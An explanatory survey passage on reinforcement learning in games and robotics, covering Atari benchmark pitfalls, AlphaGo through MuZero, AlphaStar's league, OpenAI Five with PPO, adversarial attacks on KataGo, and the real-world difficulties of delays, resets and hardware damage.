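*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a model-free agent that reached human level under this budget. EfficientZero, a slower model-based agent, had already done so. BBF learns more from each frame by updating its network eight times per decision, whereas DQN updates once every four decisions. It also uses a much larger network. Either change alone tends to make an agent fit its first few experiences too closely, so BBF regularly moves the weights in part of its network halfway back to random values and resets the final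 layers completely. After each reset, it learns from ten rewards at a time and gradually reduces this to three, which makes learning fast at first and estimates more accurate later. Training takes about six hours on one graphics processor.

The claim that BBF reaches human level rests on its *interquartile mean*, the average score after discarding the lowest and highest quarters of all runs. This is just above the tester's 100%, but BBF beats the tester on only 12 of the 26 games. The interquartile mean is less sensitive than the mean to a few huge scores, but it is also insensitive to failure, since an agent's scores on its six worst games could drop to zero without changing it.

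| Agent | Games | Frames per game | Time at normal speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 57 | 200 million | 38.6 days | median 79% |
| Rainbow | 57 | 200 million | 38.6 days | median 223% |
| Agent57 | 57 | up to 78 billion | 41 years | above the tester on all 57 |
| BBF | 26 | 400,000 | 111 minutes | interquartile mean just above 100% |

Recent work mostly tries to reach high scores with less computing or less play. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) added six improvements to Rainbow and reached an interquartile mean of 740% on 60 games. Their agent trains on 200 million frames in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop computer, whereas Rainbow needed about ten days.

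In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox trained five BBF networks together under the two-hour limit and averaged their value estimates. To save computing, they made two updates per decision instead of eight. The group of five scored 96%, a single BBF network 84%, and one network widened to the same total size only 72%. The group used about eight times as much computing as a single BBF, which might be worthwhile when experience is the scarce resource, as it is with a robot.

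### Memorised games

An Atari console has no source of randomness, so the same commands from the same start always produce the same game. An agent can therefore score well by repeating a memorised sequence of commands without looking at the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It records every sequence of commands it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally deviates in search of a better one. In Asterix it scored 6,909, about twice DQN's score under the same conditions. In an earlier comparison that used a different procedure, the Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

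As a safeguard, DQN's evaluation began each test game with up to 30 frames in which the agent did nothing, so that its starting position varied. But the game was still deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues report that programs like the Brute still do well. They proposed *sticky actions* instead. On every frame, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous command instead of carrying out the new one. The delays are short, with only about a 0.4% chance of lasting four frames or more, but they are enough to disrupt a memorised sequence.

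| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

DQN's scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that it was responding to the screen. Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to random commands because a single wrong move can be fatal in some games, such as Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and can fall off its edge. Under sticky actions, an agent can guard against this by releasing the joystick early.

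The safeguard is still not universal. Keen Technologies points out that results on Atari 100k, including BBF's, come from the deterministic games.

### How much of a score is luck?

Two runs of the same program can end with very different scores, because each starts from different random weights and explores differently. After a billion frames, the agent MEME averaged 238,453 points in Q*bert, with a spread of plus or minus 272,387. When scores vary this much, a few runs may give little evidence of which method is better.

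Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They ran several Atari 100k algorithms 100 times on each game, while researchers had typically used only a handful of runs. The median scores from small samples varied so much that some published comparisons did not hold up. They recommended reporting the interquartile mean with an interval that shows its uncertainty. To calculate the interval, a program resamples the existing runs thousands of times, recomputes the score each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Feigenbaum and colleagues follow this procedure with five runs per game.

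The choice of when to measure an agent can also inflate its score. DQN's published scores came from the best version of the network found during training. Machado and colleagues object that this hides instability, since an agent may reach a high score and then lose the ability to play that well. They saw this happen in Centipede with an older kind of agent that learned from hand-designed features. They recommend reporting the average score over the previous 100 training episodes at several fixed points in training, so that the results reflect any late collapse.

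### Unfamiliar levels and other games

Researchers normally test Atari agents on the same game they trained on. To see how much the agents relied on familiar situations, Hessel and colleagues also started test games from positions a human expert had reached. Rainbow's median score fell from 223% to 153%, and DQN's from 79% to 68%. Hessel's team interpreted the difference as a measure of how much an agent had overfitted to its own play.

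A stricter test needs levels that the agent has never seen, and most Atari games offer too few. OpenAI researchers led by Karl Cobbe built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels, so that they could train an agent on one set and test it on another. Agents did noticeably worse on new levels even after training on as many as 16,000. Procgen, a later collection, has 16 games built on the same design. A physical robot always faces situations it hasn't trained on, as the CoinRun agent does at test time, because no two rooms or objects are quite the same.

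Skill also doesn't accumulate from one game to the next. Each score in the tables above comes from a separate network that used the same algorithm to learn a single game from scratch. Keen Technologies reports that when one agent learns games in sequence and then returns to an old one, it starts at almost random performance. It relearns the game faster than the first time, so it retains something, but a person can stop playing a game for years and keep much of the skill. Researchers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*. It likely happens because the millions of small weight changes made for one game gradually overwrite what the network had learned about another.

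Earlier training can even make later learning harder, an effect called *negative transfer*. The talk notes cite Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many games in parallel, for which a new game was harder to learn than it would have been without the others. The notes are based on experience, not a controlled experiment, so they don't establish how large these effects are. A table of 57 separate scores cannot measure whether training on one game helps or hurts learning another.

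### From the mathematics to the software

Researchers define their algorithms for a Markov decision process and then test them on software. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), Pablo Samuel Castro, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of BBF, argues that they seldom say exactly how the software corresponds to the decision process. He considers this one reason why methods are hard to move to new problems.

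An agent's Atari score depends partly on how researchers set up the game. The number of stacked frames determines what the agent treats as the state, and changing it can greatly affect DQN's performance. Some popular libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life, while others end it only when the game is over. Castro found that this option alone can change DQN's scores considerably. Researchers also train agents to maximise discounted, clipped rewards but grade them on the raw total.

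When Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of the Atari games, the ranking depended on which games he chose. He also cites work in which rankings changed with the length of training and with the *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose by hand. In one case, researchers reported that their new method beat Rainbow under the two-hour budget, but others then showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger. If rankings change this easily within Atari, they are weak evidence about which method will work best on a robot arm.

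Castro wants researchers to use Atari to find out why methods work, though he grants that it may have outlived its usefulness if the aim is only to play the games well. Its games are familiar and varied, and people can adapt them to new questions. One recent version replaces the eighteen joystick commands with three continuous numbers, so that researchers can compare discrete and continuous control on the same games. Castro also repeats the call to tune and test methods on separate games, and recommends studying results game by game instead of relying on a single average.

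*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN, introduced ten years earlier to fix overestimation, removed only part of it because its two networks are too similar. Training two separate value functions reduced the overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

Keen Technologies argues that agents still can't handle several basic problems in simple games, and that more complicated games won't help solve them. It proposes a benchmark in which one agent cycles through a set of Atari games, with sticky actions and without being told which game it is playing. Only its scores in the final cycle would count, so it would need to learn quickly, remember old games and benefit from what they have in common. To pass, the agent would have to at least outscore BBF trained from scratch on each game.

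## How did agents master Go, StarCraft and Dota?

Atari agents learned alone, and in most games the score they learned from changed often. Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 are contests, so the result that matters comes only at the end, and the difficulty depends on the opponent. Researchers dealt with both problems largely through self-play, as Tesauro had with TD-Gammon, but on a far larger scale. The systems differed in how much they planned before each move, how much they learned from human play, and which copies of themselves they played against.

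### A network that guides a search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. A player has about 250 legal moves at a time, and a game lasts about 150 moves. Chess has fewer possible games, and chess programs handled it by scoring millions of positions with a hand-written formula. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that nobody found a formula that worked for Go, so programs had to learn one.

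*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had two networks. The policy network suggested moves, and the value network estimated who would win from a given position. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by policy gradient. The value network learned from games that the policy network played against itself.

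AlphaGo used both networks inside a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each *simulation* starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. The program evaluates that position, adds it to the tree, and includes the result in the average value of every move on the path.

The program needs a rule for choosing which move to follow at each step. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the version used in MuZero, a later program in the same line. It follows the move with the highest score:

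score = Q + P × √N / (1 + n) × c

Q is the average value the search has found so far through the move, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move. n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total number of tries across all moves from the position. The factor c is 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays close to 1.25 until N reaches the thousands.

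Suppose a position has three plausible moves and the search has tried them 100 times in total, so √N is 10 and c is about 1.255.

| Move | P | n | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.106 | 0.656 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.52 | 0.145 | **0.665** |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.209 | 0.629 |

A has the better average, but the next simulation follows B because the search has examined B less. If that simulation ends in a poor position worth 0.30, B's average falls to 0.512 and its score to 0.652. A now has the highest score, so the search returns to it. After the last simulation, the program normally plays the move it has tried most often.

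The search needs a simulator that is exact and fast, because the program must compute the exact position that follows each move it considers, and it does this many times before playing a stone. The rules of Go provide such a simulator with almost no extra work.

### Learning without human games, then without the rules

AlphaGo Zero, described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, learned without human games. Its single network started from random weights and played against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network can be trained to match the search results. In the example above, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but the search divided its visits 70, 25 and 5. Training would shift the network's probabilities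 towards 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The next search then starts from better probabilities and can improve on them again.

The network also learns to predict the winner. For each position, training reduces the following loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's prediction of z. The second term compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's proportions π, summed over all moves. The third penalizes large weights θ, and its c is a small constant unrelated to the one in the search rule. The target z requires an unambiguous winner, which the rules determine at the end of every game without a human judge. That result is then used to label every position in the game.

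| Program, playing Go | Human games | Rules inside the search | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | yes | several months | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, small network | no | yes | 4.9 million games, 3 days | beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, large network | no | yes | 29 million games, 40 days | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | no | yes | 21 million games, 34 hours | beat the small AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
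| MuZero | no | no | 1 million batches of 2,048 positions | slightly stronger than AlphaZero |

AlphaGo Master used the newer algorithm together with human data, and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to copy human experts. It predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's own network, but AlphaGo Zero beat it after a day of self-play training.

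Searching ahead during play remained important after training. The large version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero dropped a trick that relied on the symmetry of the Go board and used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Its training took only nine hours because 5,000 specialised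 processors generated about 1,360 games a second.

*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. As with DQN, the algorithm was the same for every game, but each game had its own network.

AlphaZero still used the rules in its search to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaced all three with a learned model. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts good moves and the eventual result. Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five moves of a real game. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as the predictions are right.

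Schrittwieser and colleagues observe that the need for rules or an accurate simulator had kept this kind of planning out of robotics, and they hoped a learned model would change that. Their results partly support this hope. In Go, MuZero's model remained reliable in searches of ten seconds, about a hundred times longer than the searches used in training. With 200 million frames per Atari game, a version of MuZero reached a median score of 731%, roughly three times Rainbow's. But on Atari, searching beyond about 100 simulations did not improve scores further, possibly because the model was less accurate there. MuZero also still needed a simulator for practice, because it had to learn its model from real play. Its strongest Atari version used 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at normal speed.

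### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Calderone, Keet and colleagues (2017) proposed it in their paper *StarCraft II* as a harder test than earlier games because much of the map is hidden, a player may command hundreds of units, and the benefit of a decision can come thousands of steps later. The first standard agents reached only novice level, and only on small practice tasks taken from the game.

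DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games, with a separate agent for each of StarCraft's three playable races, according to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). Because the agents started from human play rather than random play, they did not have to discover by chance that they should put up buildings and train soldiers before attacking.

Plain self-play has a weakness in a game like this. Strategies can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors: an early attack beats a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence beats the early attack, and the investor beats the defender. An agent that trains only against its latest version may go round the cycle, forgetting how to beat strategies it has stopped meeting. DeepMind therefore trained a *league* of agents with different jobs:

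- *Main agents* play against themselves and everyone else in the league, and have to become strong against all of them.
- *Main exploiters* play only against current and earlier main agents, and look for their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* look for strategies that the league as a whole cannot handle.

The training system periodically resets the exploiters to the agent trained only to imitate humans, so that they keep finding different attacks. An exploiter is useful if it beats the main agent in a way that the main agent must then learn to counter, even if it is not a good all-round player.

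The league relied on opponents that could be copied. DeepMind could save a permanent copy of an agent at any stage of training and bring it back as an opponent whenever it was useful. A human training partner gets tired and, after improving, cannot return to last month's level of skill.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar, playing against people online, reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind (2019) said it played on the official server, with the same maps and conditions as its human opponents. The ranking does not show that AlphaStar could beat the best professionals.

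By then players had been arguing for months about whether the contest was fair. In January 2019, DeepMind had shown an earlier version that beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Each of its agents had trained on up to 200 years of play. That version received information about every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a person sees one screenful and has to move the camera. It made fewer actions per minute on average than the professionals, but in battles it exceeded 1,000, and its clicks were perfectly accurate. Critics concluded that it was winning through control no human could match, which would make its victories poor evidence of strategic skill. Komincz then won a live game against a version that had to move its own camera, though a single game is weak evidence.

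For the later online games, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. Nature Asia contrasted it with earlier StarCraft programs, some of which had used tens of thousands of actions a minute, and called it the first agent to reach the top tier of a professional esport without the game being simplified. The limits remove most of the objection, but the two sides were still unequal because AlphaStar received its units as a list of data and did not have to recognise them on screen or aim a mouse.

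### OpenAI Five and PPO

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one hero. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one network, one for each hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions, each with thousands of possible actions. OpenAI trained the system with a standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on a very large scale. The system used no tree search and did not learn a model of the game.

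PPO is an actor-critic method that fixes a problem with ordinary policy gradients. The estimates of which actions were good come from games that the old policy played. If an update changes the policy too much, those estimates no longer apply, and performance can collapse. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore removed the incentive for large changes. For each recorded action, PPO calculates the ratio between the new and old probabilities of choosing it:

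r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

It then adjusts the network to increase the average of this quantity over the recorded actions:

L = min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

A is the *advantage*, or how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. The clip function moves r to the nearer limit if r is outside the range, which is 0.8 to 1.2 when ε is 0.2.

Suppose the old policy gave attacking a probability of 0.10. The table gives the objective for two possible new probabilities, when attacking turned out well (A = 2) and when it turned out badly (A = −2).

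| A | New probability | r | r × A | Clipped r × A | L | Effect on the next adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | no gain from raising it further |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | raise it |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | no gain from lowering it further |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | lower it |

In the first and third rows, the policy has already moved far enough in the right direction, and moving further does not change L. In the other two, it has moved in the wrong direction, and taking the minimum keeps the full gradient to correct the mistake.

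Schulman and colleagues developed PPO on simulated robots as well as games. They chose its settings using seven robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, because the unclipped policy became much worse than random on one task. Of 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, but a rival method, ACER, finished ahead in more games than PPO did. OpenAI also used the training system behind OpenAI Five to train a robot hand.

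OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. It relied most heavily on *unlimited copies* of the game. At its peak, each update used nearly three million time steps from games running in parallel. In smaller experiments, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that data a few minutes out of date also slowed it. They therefore used each piece about once before discarding it, whereas BBF repeatedly reused its two hours of Atari play.

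Training ran for ten months, during which the game's publisher kept changing the rules and OpenAI kept changing the network. Starting again each time would have cost too much, so the team transferred the trained weights to each new version, a process they called *surgery*. They later trained a second agent from scratch on the final version. It needed two months and about a fifth of the computing, and beat the original in over 98% of games. Surgery had saved a lot of time, but it left the agent weaker than training from scratch would have.

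On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0, under several restrictions:

- The game used 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once.
- Hand-written scripts decided which items and abilities to buy and controlled the courier that delivers items.
- The agent read about 16,000 values directly from the game at each step, while a person has to click around the map to find the same information.
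- It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, against about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see.
- Its reward included resources gathered and heroes killed as well as winning.

Berner and colleagues did not think the difference in what the two sides could see biased the comparison much. The smaller set of heroes is harder to dismiss as a source of bias, because much of the skill in Dota is knowing how the heroes interact.

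### Strong on average, weak at the worst

A match against champions tests an agent against a few excellent players, who may not find its weaknesses. OpenAI therefore opened its agent to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 teams. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and without those its win rate was 99.0%. This is good evidence that ordinary creative play could not reliably beat it, but four days is a short time to look for a weakness, and nobody trained a program to find one.

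In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an *adversary* to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network during its search but could not see the network's weights, and it could make only legal moves.

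The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it. The second, more serious adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

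| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is far stronger than any human at 4,096 simulations per move, but an adversary, a program trained to exploit its weaknesses, could beat it. The adversary took about 14% as much computing to train as KataGo and lost to human amateurs. More search helped KataGo but did not make it safe from the adversary, and ten million simulations can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

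KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. Later versions of KataGo beat the original adversary almost every time. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a defended version that used 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the KataGo developer's own, which by then had run much longer. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network running 65,536 simulations per move. The second was an arms race in which KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary but lost 42% of games to the last one at the same number of simulations. The third replaced KataGo's usual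 kind of image-processing network with a vision transformer, a newer design, which lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it.

The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the arms-race version at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The defences worked well against any fixed attack but failed when the attacker could adapt. A person who has seen one ring captured can recognise a longer or thinner one, whereas KataGo seemed to need separate training for each variation.

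These results show that superhuman average play does not imply robust play, even in a game with exact rules and a limited choice of moves. They don't show how often such a weakness would matter if no opponent were searching for it. People had played and studied with KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses.

Changing the network design did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only opponents that choose moves the way it does may never see the positions it misjudges. Both teams suggest training against a more varied population, as AlphaStar's league did with its exploiters, but neither tested whether that would have protected KataGo. The same question arises for robots that learn soccer by self-play.

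## Which conditions do games provide that robots lack?

The agents that mastered Atari, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 trained in software, where learning is easier than on a physical machine. Researchers can pause a game while the agent computes, restart it on command and run as many copies as they can pay for. The game reports the score without error, and nothing breaks when the agent loses. The rules rarely change, the inputs contain no noise, and in Atari and Go the agent picks from a fixed list of moves.

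*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine difficulties that arise outside games, in data centres and recommender systems as well as robots. It notes that researchers had studied them separately but had rarely tackled them all at once. Each condition that robots lack impairs a different part of the learning algorithm.

### A world that does not wait

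Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that an action takes effect at once. On a robot, sensor signals arrive late because they must be processed and transmitted, and motors, gearboxes and limbs can't change speed instantly. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013) reports that most robots run at a fixed rate of 500 to 3,000 steps a second, so the effect of a command may appear only several steps later.

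Suppose each action takes effect n steps after the agent chooses it. The next state is then a random draw from

s_{t+1} ~ p( · | s_t, a_{t−n})

This is no longer a Markov decision process, even with perfect sensors, because the prediction depends on a past action, a_{t−n}, that the current observation doesn't contain.

A cart on a rail gives a small example. It starts at position 0 and should stop at position 2. Each action moves it one place right (+1), one place left (−1) or not at all (0), and the cart carries out each action three steps after the controller chooses it. The first controller in the table receives only the cart's position. It moves the cart towards the target and chooses 0 when the cart is there. The second also receives the three pending actions and calculates where the cart will be when they finish.

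| Step | Position, first controller | Choice | Position, second controller | Pending actions, oldest first | Position when they finish | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0, 0, +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0, +1, +1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1, +1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
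| 6 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |

The cart stays in the same place from step 0 to step 3, but the right choice changes from +1 to 0 because enough moves are already pending by step 2. The first controller can't distinguish these situations, so it overshoots to 5, turns back, overshoots to −1, and swings between those positions forever.

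The repair is to treat the position and the pending actions together as the state:

x_t = (s_t, a_{t−3}, a_{t−2}, a_{t−1})

When the agent chooses a_t, the cart carries out the oldest pending action, the other two move up, and a_t joins the end of the queue:

x_{t+1} = (s_{t+1}, a_{t−2}, a_{t−1}, a_t), where s_{t+1} ~ p( · | s_t, a_{t−3})

Everything needed to predict x_{t+1} is now in x_t and a_t, so the enlarged problem is a Markov decision process again and the usual algorithms apply.

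Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed a one-step delay, the time the agent spends choosing an action. They proved that a policy acting in real time produces the same process of states and rewards as that policy taking turns with an environment whose state includes the previous action. The theory of reinforcement learning therefore still applies to problems with a delay, though the delay makes them harder to learn.

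One reason is size. The cart has three possible actions, so there are 3³ = 27 possible three-step queues for each position. With Atari's 18 commands, there would be 5,832. Kober and colleagues describe a robot arm that bounces a ball on a paddle, with 20 numbers for its state and 7 for each action. A three-step queue would add 21 numbers, more than doubling the input.

With a delay, learning also needs more updates. In Ramstedt and Pal's one-step case, the newest action changes neither the next state nor the next reward, because it only enters the queue. A value-learning method therefore needs two updates instead of one before its estimate for an action reflects what the action did. By the same reasoning, a three-step delay would require four. When Ramstedt and Pal added the one-step delay to simulated robots, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard actor-critic method, performed worse.

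Ramstedt and Pal saw that the agent should not have to learn how the queue moves, since the designer already knows. They built this knowledge into a new algorithm, which learned much faster than SAC under the delay. On four of six tasks, it even beat SAC running without the delay. They attribute this partly to a separate change, merging the actor and critic into one network, so the experiment doesn't show that a delay can be harmless.

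The larger state does not make the robot react any sooner either. If somebody bumps the cart, the correction still arrives three steps late. This fix also assumes that the delay is known and constant. If it varies, the agent can't be sure which of its past actions have already taken effect.

### Slow networks

Designers can reduce the part of the delay that comes from the agent's own computing. Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018), in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, did so by reordering the steps in the learning loop. In the usual version of SARSA, a value-learning method related to Q-learning, the agent observes, chooses its next action, updates its estimates, and then acts. Their version acts before updating, as Javed and colleagues' Atari-playing robot also does. In a turn-based environment, the two versions learn exactly the same thing.

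One experiment compared the usual SARSA with a reordered version, using a robot arm moving down towards an egg. A person pressed a button to stop the arm, and the agent had learned beforehand to stop it when its input changed. Each learning update included an extra 50 milliseconds to imitate a larger learning system. In 80 attempts with each method, by four people, the usual SARSA failed to stop in time more than four times as often as the reordered version, which did about as well as a hard-wired stop. The task had only two states and two actions, so it tested little besides reaction time.

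Changing the order removes the wait for learning but not the time the network takes to choose an action. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes *latency*, the time from an observation to the action based on it, from *throughput*, the number of observations the agent can process in a given time. Suppose a robot needs a command every 20 milliseconds and its network takes 60. One computer can supply a new command only at every third step, and the robot has to repeat the old command in between. Three computers that start 20 milliseconds apart can supply a new command at every step. But each command will still depend on an observation that is 60 milliseconds old, so the extra computers improve throughput without reducing latency.

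A robot has to act in real time, which limits how far it can use the methods that worked for Go. A tree search gets better the longer it runs, but a robot that is losing its balance has to act on whatever answer is ready. A larger network may also choose better actions but choose them too late.

### Starting again

One line of code resets a game to its starting position. In a robot experiment, somebody usually has to put a pole back in the robot's hand or an object back on the table. Laboratories often build machinery to do this. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a second robot that picked up fallen balls.

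To find out what resets contribute, they trained SAC on a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a given position and orientation. They varied whether the object went back to a starting position after each attempt, whether the agent received exact positions or camera images, and whether its reward was exact or came from a network trained on examples of success. The table gives the approximate number of samples needed to reach a set accuracy during training.

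| Input | Reward | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | Exact | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Exact positions | Learned from examples | 700,000 | 1 million |
| Camera images | Exact | 800,000 | Failed |
| Camera images | Learned from examples | Failed | Failed |

Even the successes in the last column were misleading, because the policies trained without resets did very badly when Zhu and colleagues tested them from new starting positions. Once the hand had moved the object to the goal during training, it kept the object there and collected reward, so it got little practice anywhere else. Resets save labour and also give the agent practice in the situations where it will have to succeed.

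Earlier researchers had trained a second policy to bring the object back to one starting position, but the main policy then depended too much on that position. Zhu and colleagues instead alternated the main policy with one that earned reward for reaching unfamiliar states, much like Agent57's bonus for new screens. They also trained a network to compress the camera images into a few useful numbers. With both changes, a real three-fingered hand learned several skills without human help. The method still needs a task in which the robot can undo what it has done, which excludes tasks such as breaking an egg.

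### One machine that can break

OpenAI Five could learn from many games at once, but a robotics laboratory may have only one robot, which can't run faster than real time. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) reports that a four-legged robot called Minitaur could learn to walk in simulation in two to three hours. Deep reinforcement learning often needs tens of millions of samples to learn a useful way of walking, which could take months to collect on the robot itself. A separate project on grasping collected data over several months, using seven robot arms supervised by one person.

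The lack of copies changes which algorithm is best. PPO suited OpenAI Five, which had so many fresh games that it could discard each piece of experience after about one use. Researchers on the robot projects found that methods that can reuse old experience need roughly a tenth as much data as those that can't, and that methods with a model of the environment may need only a tenth of that. Even a good algorithm needs tuning, and testing each new setting may take another long run on the robot.

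Failure can also damage a robot. In Atari, an agent that explores with a random command may lose a life in the game. On Minitaur, random commands made the legs jerk and wore out the motors, and the robot kept falling because it had not yet learned to balance.

One response is to set limits on the agent as well as giving it a reward. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest return R(π) that keeps each kind of damage below its limit:

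maximise R(π), subject to C_k(π) ≤ V_k for every k

C_k might be the total time a joint spends beyond its safe angle, and V_k the most time the designer will allow. But an agent that has never exceeded a limit may not know where the limit is. Some methods exceed the limits many times in training before they produce a policy that stays within them, so they are of little use if the first violation breaks the robot.

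Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried the simpler approach of mixing safety into the reward:

r = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of limits respected

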